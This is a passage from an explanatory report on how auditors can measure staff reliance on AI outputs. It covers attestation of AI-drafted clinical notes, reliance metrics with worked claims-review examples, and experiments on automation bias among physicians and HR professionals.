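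An earlier TIGTA report said that the IRS should use the results of its examinations, when available, to monitor and improve its models, according to Accounting Today's *IRS leveraging AI for audits amid layoffs*. The recommendation concerned the models, but the same results could in principle help assess examiners, for example by showing who keeps pursuing an issue that the model flagged after the taxpayer's records have explained it.

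Auditors also need to know which tools staff have, because they cannot sample decisions from a system they do not know exists. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another audit of the IRS, GAO found that the agency's inventory of AI applications left out some of the ways it was using AI.

### Attestation as evidence

The Ontario audit contains the most specific proposal for checking human review. OntarioMD, a body that supports doctors' use of digital tools, had issued guidelines on manually reviewing AI-drafted notes, but doctors did not have to attest in the software that they had done so. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario require vendors to make this attestation mandatory in their software. Supply Ontario agreed, but committed only to working with vendors on whether mandatory attestation would be feasible in future purchases.

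An enforced attestation proves only that someone using the doctor's account clicked a button at a particular time, not that the doctor read the note. If the software will not release a note without the click, nearly every released note will have an attestation, and careful and careless doctors will have almost identical records.

Attestations could conceal many serious errors, as a rough calculation shows. VA OIG cites a study in which Elham Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.5% in AI-generated clinical documentation. They classed 44% of these hallucinations as major, meaning that they might affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If the rate applies to each sentence and errors occur independently, about 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one major hallucination. A doctor who signed 100 such notes unread would approve about 18 with a major hallucination,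 while a doctor who found and corrected every error would approve none, yet both would have 100 attestations. The first doctor would also have little reason to suspect a problem, because about 82 of the notes would contain no major hallucination.

The Auditor General of Ontario was sceptical of vendors' attestations. Vendors had signed statements that the notes they submitted for the accuracy test were unedited, but the auditors objected that vendors worked offline and could have processed the recordings several times or altered the results. They recommended live demonstrations in future. They also criticised Supply Ontario for relying on vendors' own declarations about security and privacy, because vendors could overstate their compliance.

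Attestations by vendors and by doctors share a weakness as evidence because both come from the people being examined. Vendors have a commercial reason to overstate, and a doctor may be in a hurry to leave at the end of a long clinic. The auditors addressed this for vendors by watching the system work. For doctors, auditors could observe the reviews or compare a sample of signed notes with the consultations.

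VA OIG's inspectors used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence for their own report. They state in it that they confirmed that the output was faithful to the source material and took full responsibility for the published text. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but they do not say how many outputs they corrected or whether every member of the team checked with equal care.

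Attestation is still worth having because it creates a record linking a named person to a particular output, which the VA lacked. If a clinic later discovers that its software confused two drugs, it can use the attestations to find the affected notes and the doctors who approved them. The time of each click may also be useful alongside other operational records.

The attestation also assigns responsibility. A doctor who has confirmed a review cannot easily claim later that nobody expected one. This may encourage some doctors to read more carefully, though the Auditor General of Ontario offers no evidence on how many would. For UK audit firms, ACCA's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* states the general principle that the human auditor always remains accountable, whatever tools the firm uses. Holding someone accountable in this way is fair only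 if they have the time, information and authority to do the review. Otherwise, a manager can use the attestation to shift blame for a poor tool or an impossible workload onto the member of staff who signed last. Whether a signature satisfies a legal requirement for human review is a separate question.

A clinic could make the attestation more informative by asking for something specific, such as the prescribed drug. The doctor could enter it before seeing the draft, and the software could then highlight any difference. This would address the error that 12 of the 20 Ontario systems made, but not missing details of a patient's mental health. Adding a question for every possible error would soon use up the time that the scribe was supposed to save.

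Reperformance on a sample of attested notes would provide stronger evidence. The auditor would need the recording, the AI's original draft and the note the doctor signed. Without the draft, the auditor could find errors that remain in the signed note, but could not tell whether a correct note had been correct from the start or the doctor had fixed it. If the draft named the wrong drug and the doctor signed it unchanged, the attestation failed as a safeguard in that case, although the auditor still would not know whether the doctor had skipped the review or had read the note and missed the mistake.

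## How reliance is calculated from individual cases

To calculate reliance, an auditor needs to know what the doctor would have written unaided, which the recording, the AI's draft and the signed note do not show. Researchers usually get this information from the judge-advisor design, in which the judge is the person who decides and the advisor is the AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the design to research on how people take advice from one another.

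Suppose a claims reviewer is deciding whether to pay an insurance claim. The reviewer reads the file and records an initial decision. The software then shows its recommendation, and the reviewer decides again. If the researcher knows the right answer, they can tell from each claim whether the recommendation changed the decision and whether the change was an improvement.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation changes the task. A reviewer who has committed to an answer may defend it, or may study the file more carefully than a colleague who sees the recommendation from the start. Some reviewers would also change their minds on a second look without any advice. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by asking for a second decision on some claims without showing a recommendation.

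### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Suppose the reviewer decides 200 claims in this way and changes an initial decision only when the AI disagrees with it. Because there are only two possible answers, the reviewer and the AI agree whenever both are wrong.

| Initial decision | AI output | Claims | What the reviewer did | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | Kept the decision in all 140 | 140 |
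| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switched in 28, kept the decision in 12 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Switched in 9, kept the decision in 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Kept the decision in all 5 | 0 |

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's output, here 182 out of 200, or 91%. But 145 of the initial decisions, made before the reviewer saw the output, already matched it, so the agreement rate does not distinguish the AI's influence from coincidence.

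*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses "switch rate" to mean the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the output. The reviewer switched in 37 of 55 disagreements, or 67%. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch rate as a share of all decisions, which would make it 18.5%, so anyone comparing two offices should check that both used the same denominator. Neither definition distinguishes good changes from bad ones. The reviewer could have finished with anywhere from 162 to 192 right decisions, depending on which claims the 37 switches were on.

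Weight of advice applies when the answer is a number:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the reviewer first values damage at £4,000, the AI says £6,000 and the reviewer settles on £5,000, the weight is 0.5 because the reviewer moved halfway to the AI's figure. A weight of 0 means that the reviewer did not move, and a weight of 1 means that the reviewer adopted the AI's figure. The formula does not include the true cost, so the weight here is 0.5 whether that cost was £5,800, in which case the advice improved the estimate, or £4,200, in which case the advice made it worse.

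A mean weight of 0.5 could come from someone who always moves halfway towards the AI's figure, or from someone who adopts half of its figures and ignores the rest. The formula also exaggerates trivial changes when the reviewer's initial figure is close to the AI's. A reviewer who begins at £5,950, sees the AI's figure of £6,000 and ends at £5,900 gets a weight of −1 for a £50 change. If the initial figure is identical to the AI's, the weight is undefined.

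### Two ratios from the cases of disagreement

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a method that uses only the cases in which the person and the AI first disagree and one of them is right. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out its four possible results, shown here with the claims reviewer's figures:

- **Correct AI reliance:** the person was wrong and switched to a right output (28 claims).
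- **Incorrect self-reliance:** the person was wrong and rejected a right output (12 claims).
- **Correct self-reliance:** the person was right and rejected a wrong output (6 claims).
- **Over-reliance:** the person was right and switched to a wrong output (9 claims).

These counts give two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of initial errors that the person corrected when the AI output was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct initial answers that the person kept when the AI output was wrong.

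relative AI reliance = 28 / (28 + 12) = 0.70

relative self-reliance = 6 / (6 + 9) = 0.40

Both would be 1 for a perfect judge of advice. The reviewer finished with 174 right decisions, or 87%, compared with 77.5% for the initial decisions and 90% for the AI. The software helped overall, because it led the reviewer to correct 28 decisions and make 9 new errors. However, the reviewer would have made six more right decisions by accepting every recommendation.

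A relative AI reliance of 0.70 needs to be read alongside the other ratio. In disagreements with the AI, the reviewer followed its advice 70% of the time when it was right and 60% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests little ability to tell right advice from wrong. Switching equally often but at random would have produced about 172 right decisions on average. The reviewer's judgement about when to switch therefore added about two right decisions across 200 claims.

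Combining the ratios into one score hides how often a person follows the AI. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies the method to advice from a language model, divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. A score of 1 means the person follows both equally often. The reviewer scores 0.70 / 0.60, or about 1.17, but a person who followed 7% of right advice and 6% of wrong advice would get the same score while barely using the AI. Separate ratios also show trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

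Older studies often count every case, including those in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Counted that way, the reviewer under-relied on 12 of 180 right outputs, or 7%. Counting only the initial disagreements gives 12 of 40, or 30%. Both figures are correct. The 7% is how often the organisation loses the benefit of a right output, and the 30% is how often the reviewer rejects a right output that contradicts an initial mistake.

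Reviewers may have relied on the AI even in cases where the two agreed. In the five claims where the reviewer and the AI were both wrong, the matching recommendation may have reassured the reviewer, who might otherwise have checked again. Raees and Papangelis describe an approach by Cabitza and colleagues that labels such cases "detrimental reliance", but the label assumes that the AI influenced the reviewer, which auditors cannot establish from the recorded answers.

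The ratios can also mislead when an auditor compares two members of staff. An expert who makes few initial errors will probably make them on the most confusing files, where it is also hardest to recognise that the AI is right. The expert could therefore have a lower relative AI reliance than a novice and still make more correct decisions. For a fair comparison, the auditor would give both people the same cases and also report their initial accuracy. The reviewer's 0.40 is based on only 15 claims, so chance could have affected it considerably.

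### When nobody recorded an initial answer

In most live work, staff see the AI's output before they decide, so there is no initial answer to compare with their final one. Auditors can instead ask a separate group to decide the same cases without the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for datasets that lacked initial answers. If 40% of the unaided group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 10% of the advised group do, the advice appears to have removed 30 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, a rate of 0.75. This is an estimate for the group and doesn't identify which members changed their minds.

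An auditor can assess one person's reliance using signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is unclear. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people whose job is to catch an AI's errors. The signal is a wrong output, so rejecting a wrong output counts as a hit and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm. The paper also treats unfair outputs as errors, and an auditor who does the same must choose a standard of fairness before counting anything.

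The theory assumes that each output gives the person some impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong outputs tend to give a stronger impression than right ones, but the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The person rejects an output when the impression passes a certain threshold. If both sets of impressions follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then:

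d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Caseworkers B and C, from the example of 1,000 cases, had the same override rate but very different sensitivities. B rejected 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.90. C rejected 15% and 10% respectively, which gives about 0.25.

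A second quantity, response bias, shows where the person sets the threshold:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A value of 0 means the threshold is midway between the two averages, and a positive value means the person is reluctant to reject. B scores about 0.70 and C about 1.16. Some reluctance makes sense when 90% of outputs are right. With the same sensitivity and the best threshold, B would be more reluctant, rejecting about 42 wrong outputs and 16 right ones, and would make about 926 right decisions instead of 915. That calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If missing a wrong output did much more harm than rejecting a right one, B's actual threshold could be the better choice.

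Auditors need to check how published figures were calculated before comparing them. Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative value in their figures means a tendency to accept. They also calculate both rates only from cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

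Sensitivity cannot be calculated directly for Caseworker A, who accepts everything, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does this when measuring how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones. Applied to A, the correction produces a sensitivity of about 0.68, well above C's, although A never rejected anything. This happens only because A saw 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, so the correction lowers the acceptance rate more for the wrong outputs. An auditor should record that A's sensitivity could not be measured.

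A more basic limit is that, without initial answers, sensitivity (d′) can show how well a person catches wrong outputs, but it mixes skill at the task with skill in using the AI. In the example of the claims reviewer's 200 decisions, the final decisions on all the claims give a sensitivity of about 0.98. If the reviewer had ignored every recommendation, it would have been about 1.44, because a competent person departs from many wrong outputs just by doing the job. Yet ignoring the AI would have reduced the reviewer's accuracy from 87% to 77.5%. The 55 disagreements alone give a sensitivity of about 0.27, which is closer to a measure of how well the reviewer judges advice.

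### Separating the amount of reliance from its aim

Guo and colleagues' *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates the wrong amount of reliance from poor discrimination and gives a way to calculate the loss each causes. It measures the reliance level only over disagreements, so the claims reviewer's level is 37 out of 55. It then compares the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information.

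The calculation needs four numbers:

1. **The baseline** is the better result of always following the AI or always following the person's initial answer. Here the AI is better, with 180 right decisions.
2. **The benchmark** is the ideal decision-maker's result. If the file always revealed who was right, this would be 195, because only the five claims that both got wrong would remain.
3. **The constrained benchmark** is the best possible result at the reviewer's own reliance level. Using all 37 switches on claims where the AI was right gives 192.
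4. **The actual result** is 174.

The reliance loss is the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark, or 3 claims. The discrimination loss is the constrained benchmark minus the actual result, or 18 claims. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the 15-claim gap between the baseline and the benchmark, giving 0.2 and 1.2. The two sum to more than 1 because the reviewer did worse than the baseline.

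By this definition the reviewer slightly under-relies on the AI, despite abandoning 9 of 15 right answers, because the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 40 of the 55 disagreements. The reviewer's main fault is in choosing when to switch. Telling the reviewer to trust the AI more could correct at most three claims, whereas teaching the reviewer to recognise the claims that the AI gets wrong could correct many more. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a well-known experiment, where failing to tell when the AI was right hurt participants' performance much more than relying on it too much.

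A benchmark of 195 is too demanding, because it is not always possible to tell from a real file whether the reviewer or the AI is right. The framework therefore also allows a lower benchmark, calculated by grouping similar cases and following whichever of the two is right more often in each group. Suppose 17 of the disagreements concern self-employed claimants, with the reviewer right in 12 and the AI in 5. In the other 38, the AI is right in 35 and the reviewer in 3. Following the reviewer for self-employed claimants and the AI for everyone else gives 187 right decisions. The reviewer falls 13 claims short of this benchmark, compared with 21 short of the original, and about 12 of the 13 still come from poor discrimination.

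Guo and colleagues measure losses as lost payoff, which lets an organisation give more weight to serious errors. For example, it can count wrongly refusing a claim as five times as harmful as wrongly paying one. The organisation has to choose the weights, and different choices could change which of two reviewers looks better.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes judging reliance by its result from judging it by what the person could have expected. In its example, a person is right 60% of the time on a task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person follows the AI in the one case in 100,000 that it gets wrong, that counts as over-reliance when judged by the result, even though following the AI was sensible given what they knew. An auditor who judges staff only by results could unfairly blame them for errors that nobody in their position would have caught.

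The framework assumes that people form their own view and also consult the AI, so it can mislead when someone ignores the recommendation or never thinks independently. It also treats each decision as a choice between two answers, so it does not cover a reviewer who settles on a figure between their own and the AI's.

### When the output is a long text

A caseworker who receives a two-page AI summary may correct one sentence, delete another and keep the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that agreement and switch rates are unsuitable in such cases, because they are calculated as if the person accepts or rejects a whole answer. A caseworker could also accept the AI's reasoning but not its recommendation, and it is unclear whether that should count as reliance. Raees and Papangelis report that most measures come from tasks with a fixed right answer, and that researchers have done little to adapt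 them to generated text.

Among other measures, Ibrahim and colleagues propose edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text, usually divided by the text's length. It is easy to calculate, but the amount of editing can have little to do with its importance. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg removes one character from a draft of perhaps 1,500, while rewording a few polite phrases could change a hundred. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest scoring how similar the draft and final text are in meaning, sentence by sentence or paragraph by paragraph. These scores would ignore some cosmetic changes, but may also miss the effect of adding or removing a single "not".

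Auditors learn more by recording whether the person accepted each component. Suppose an AI summary of a medical file contains 20 statements, of which 18 are right and two are wrong, and omits one important fact. The caseworker keeps 17 of the right statements and deletes the other, corrects one wrong statement but leaves the other, and misses the omission. The acceptance rate for right statements is 94%, and the rejection rate for wrong ones is 50%. The omission needs a separate count because there was no statement to accept or reject. The auditor would also need a rule for dividing text into statements and a scale for rating how serious each error is, since a caseworker who corrects a misspelt town but leaves the wrong medicine has reviewed the summary poorly.

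The initial answer is harder to identify when staff use a chat tool. A caseworker may ask for a summary, query one point, request a draft letter and form an opinion along the way, so there may be no moment when the caseworker has an independent view and the AI has a finished answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how a person uses suggestions from turn to turn, to see whether an early suggestion shapes later decisions. They also suggest recording how often people check sources. Heavy use of the answers with little checking may be a warning sign, even if the answers happened to be right.

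One proposed definition for open-ended tasks treats reliance as appropriate if the person achieved the desired outcome. This is useful when nobody can specify a single right text, but it can lead auditors to blame the AI or its user for unrelated events. If a doctor uses an accurate summary and chooses a sound treatment but the patient still gets worse, the doctor has over-relied on the summary under this definition.

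When a few facts in a text matter most, an organisation can still use part of the judge-advisor design. Before the AI's summary appears, the caseworker reads the file and records those facts, such as the claimant's diagnosis, medication and date of last employment. The auditor can then compare each initial entry with the draft, the final text and the file, and calculate the two ratios for those facts. This takes extra time and does not measure reliance on the rest of the summary.

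## What controlled experiments show about staff and AI outputs

In an experiment, researchers can require staff to answer before seeing the AI's output. They often also decide which outputs will be wrong, so they can measure over-reliance directly.

### When the output is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced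 radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, respectively. These figures don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without suggestions.

More recent trials use advice from language models. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial with ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

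Reviewers scored the quality of each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The flawed-advice group saw altered advice in only three of the six cases. If their scores on the other three were unaffected, the gap on the altered cases would be about 28 points.

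The paper attributes the difference to automation bias, but some of it may have another cause. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, and no group worked without AI. A physician who ignored the flawed advice and got the case wrong independently still lowered the average of the group given that advice. The trial therefore shows how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than with good advice, but not how often flawed advice led them to abandon a right answer.

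In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each. The physicians answered each question, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites the passages it uses, and could change their own. Because they answered first, the study can show how CORA's answers affected theirs. The published counts imply that CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%).

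The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched in 110 of 171 cases. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer in 17 of 48 cases. They also changed six other right answers to wrong ones, apparently in cases where CORA had agreed with them, which suggests that the advice was not the only reason they changed answers. CORA itself was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had always copied it.

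To test whether the apparent source of advice matters, Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice that people had written and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. If an auditor finds that a clinician follows wrong AI outputs, that clinician may follow wrong advice from a colleague just as readily.

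### Errors that appear only as a pattern

Discrimination is harder to see in a single case than a wrong diagnosis, because a recommendation to hire one man over one woman may be sound even if the system favours men. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied discrimination in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated.

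Participants were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias but still showed bias by nationality. This suggests that changing the system did more to reduce discrimination than human oversight did. The professionals weren't necessarily careless, since someone who sees recommendations one at a time has little chance of noticing the pattern.

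Gaudeul and colleagues report that overseers followed the advice of both systems 55% of the time. Yet EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre team behind the project, had earlier written that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Both statements may be true, because people choosing between two options could match about half the recommendations without looking at them.

When a system's errors follow a pattern, people can also find it harder to learn when to rely on it. Von Felten and colleagues studied class imbalance together with base rate neglect. Class imbalance occurs when some outcomes are under-represented in an AI's training data, so the AI favours the others. Base rate neglect is people's tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. For example, if 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also flags 10% of healthy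 women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. Many people, including physicians, guess far higher.

In one experiment, 46 people used lists of symptoms to judge whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They used one AI trained on balanced data and another trained on too many dengue cases. The unbalanced AI made it harder for them to rely on advice appropriately, while the balanced one helped them improve over time. The AI's bias and the participants' neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so this is weak evidence about how clinicians would behave.

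During the study, von Felten and colleagues realised that repeated use of the AI could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. This matters for anyone who plans to collect first answers from staff. A caseworker who has used a system for two years may have learned to answer as it does, in which case their first answer no longer shows what they would have thought without it.

### Whether experience predicts reliance

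Some evidence supports concentrating on junior staff when an auditor's time is limited. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong AI suggestions. But they still incorrectly rated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, so an audit that left them out would have missed many errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. But in a 2024 study of 140 radiologists by Yu and colleagues, experience did not reliably predict who gained from AI.

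In the largest recent comparison, medical experience seems to have helped people resist AI errors. Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students to diagnose skin diseases from 12 images each, with AI predictions that were wrong for about 2.5 of the 12 (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and the students deferred to the AI more. Zewe reports in MIT News that clinicians were more likely to recognise the AI's mistakes (*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

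This reading is too generous, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, only 11.5% of their first-choice diagnoses were correct. If a physician would have named the wrong disease alone, but adopted a different wrong disease from the AI, their accuracy does not fall even though they followed a wrong output.

Xu and colleagues also classed individuals as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. This label depends on skill as well as deference. A physician with average unaided accuracy who ignored the AI completely would still have a 78% chance of being wrong in both of two such cases, and a 69% chance of being wrong in all of three, assuming those cases were no harder than the rest. The label would therefore include many physicians who had not deferred to the AI. Its dependence on skill also helps explain why the participants labelled deferential were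 less accurate before they saw the AI's advice, and perhaps why there were more of them among the students.

Group averages can also hide people who respond in opposite ways. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions using AI predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations, but only 34 of the 76 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of these changes are probably chance, since anyone's score varies from one set of images to the next. The results still don't justify telling a hospital that explanations would help a particular dermatologist.

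Job titles also don't reflect personal traits that may matter. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people who enjoy effortful thinking less (a lower "need for cognition") were more likely to over-rely on AI. A hospital is unlikely to have this information about its staff, and using it to choose whom to audit would be hard to defend.

The experiments reveal little about individuals partly because each person saw so few wrong outputs.

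| Experiment | Professionals who saw wrong outputs | Cases per person | Wrong outputs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 50 | 12 |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice group | 22 physicians | 6 | 3 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | 16 | 2 on average |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | 12 | About 2.5 |

Only some wrong outputs test whether a person will abandon a right answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, only 48 decisions did so, about one per physician. A physician who failed that one test might be highly deferential or might have met an unusually convincing error. This sample is reasonable for estimating an average effect, which was the researchers' aim, but has too few decisions per physician to rank the participants.

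### Training, explanations and warnings

Organisations often respond to over-reliance with training. All 44 physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. This is a good reason not to accept a training certificate as evidence of appropriate reliance. The course may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

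A later trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a warning at the point of decision. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9).

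This result is encouraging, but the physicians may have started relying on the traffic light instead of the recommendation. The light helps when the other models detect the error. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will probably be green, and a physician who has learned to trust it may check less than before. The trial also tested both warnings together, so it doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure added anything.

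Explanations have less consistent effects. Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public, who had to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with a language model's explanation and by 8.6 with only the prediction and its confidence score. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without it. The explanation seems to have made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right. Among the physicians, language-model explanations produced the smallest improvement of the four formats, although the difference from the plain prediction could easily be due to chance.

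Citations give physicians something to check, but they don't always prevent reliance on a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no supporting citation kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer. Some passages concerned the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

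These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated them more favourably because they already found the answer persuasive. Either way, the clinicians in this study had to assess every source and many still followed the wrong answer, so a log showing that a clinician opened the sources would be poor evidence of a careful review.

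The wider literature gives no reason to expect a simple remedy for inappropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention such as an explanation improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance less appropriate, and six reported no clear effect. Twenty of the studies used novices, so an organisation choosing a remedy for experienced staff has even less evidence to guide it.

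### Answering before seeing the output

Requiring staff to give their own answer before seeing the AI's might protect independent judgement. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to diagnose each image before seeing the AI's prediction or to see the prediction from the start. Among physicians who received language-model explanations, the proportion classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the prediction from the start. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes this as a weak point in the physicians' resilience.

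However, the order made no measurable difference to final accuracy overall. This could be because seeing the AI's prediction first lowered accuracy when it was wrong and raised it when it was right, which was most of the time. The comparison also differs from ordinary work, because participants who saw the prediction first then had to reconsider their answer with it hidden, whereas in a clinic it would normally stay on the screen.

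*AI Consilium* (2026), a trial by Everett and colleagues, reports a similar result. Physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, and their performance was comparable whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Organisations therefore shouldn't promise that requiring staff to answer before seeing the AI's output will make decisions more accurate. The stronger argument for this requirement is that it leaves a record of their initial judgement.

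### From the experiment to the workplace

Wrong outputs are much more common in most of these experiments than they would be in a system worth buying. In Qazi and colleagues' experiment, half of the recommendations given to the flawed advice group were wrong. The share of wrong outputs affects how readily people should reject an output. Caseworker B, from the earlier example, had a sensitivity (the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones) of 1.90. Suppose B treats all errors as equally serious and wants to make as few as possible. B would do best by catching 83% of wrong outputs if half of all outputs are wrong, but only 14% if 2% are wrong, because catching more would mean rejecting too many right ones.

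A person could pass a test full of errors and then, with no change in skill, miss most of the errors at work. An organisation that wants that person to be more suspicious would have to say so and allow time for the extra checking.

Participants also know they are in a study, which may make them more careful than usual. But they may be less careful because no patient will suffer from a mistake and nobody will ask them to explain the decision at an inquiry. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which change between a study and a clinic.

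The experiments also differ from real work in the time and information available. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette and no other patients waiting. Xu and colleagues' physicians had only an image, without the patient's history or a physical examination. Chanda and colleagues told participants not to consult colleagues or textbooks, which a physician in doubt might well do at work. Real working conditions could therefore increase over-reliance through haste or reduce it by giving staff better opportunities to check.

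Some researchers have tried to make the setting more realistic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models have used static written cases or structured tasks. In its own experiment, the AI made suggestions during a spoken consultation with a simulated patient, while the physician was still gathering information. Randomised studies in live courts are more realistic still, because the judges decide real cases.

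A trial with real patients found no sign that physicians copied AI outputs, although laboratory results might suggest they would. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. Statistical classification could barely do better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, test orders or treatment plans. The researchers regarded this as compelling evidence that physicians had not directly adopted the chatbot's content.

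The overall pattern is useful evidence against widespread copying but weaker evidence about individuals, because a few physicians could have copied a great deal without changing it. Copying would also leave little trace in the notes if the chatbot's text resembled what physicians would have written anyway.

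## What operational records show

The software that staff use at work records what they do without a researcher present. Depending on the system, the records may include overrides and the reasons for them, the time each person spent on a case, the files they opened, the order in which they looked at things and their changes to a draft. Unlike the experiments, these records cover real cases and workloads. But organisations keep them to run a service, and the records of a careful member of staff can look much like those of a careless one.

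### Overrides in Poland and Spain

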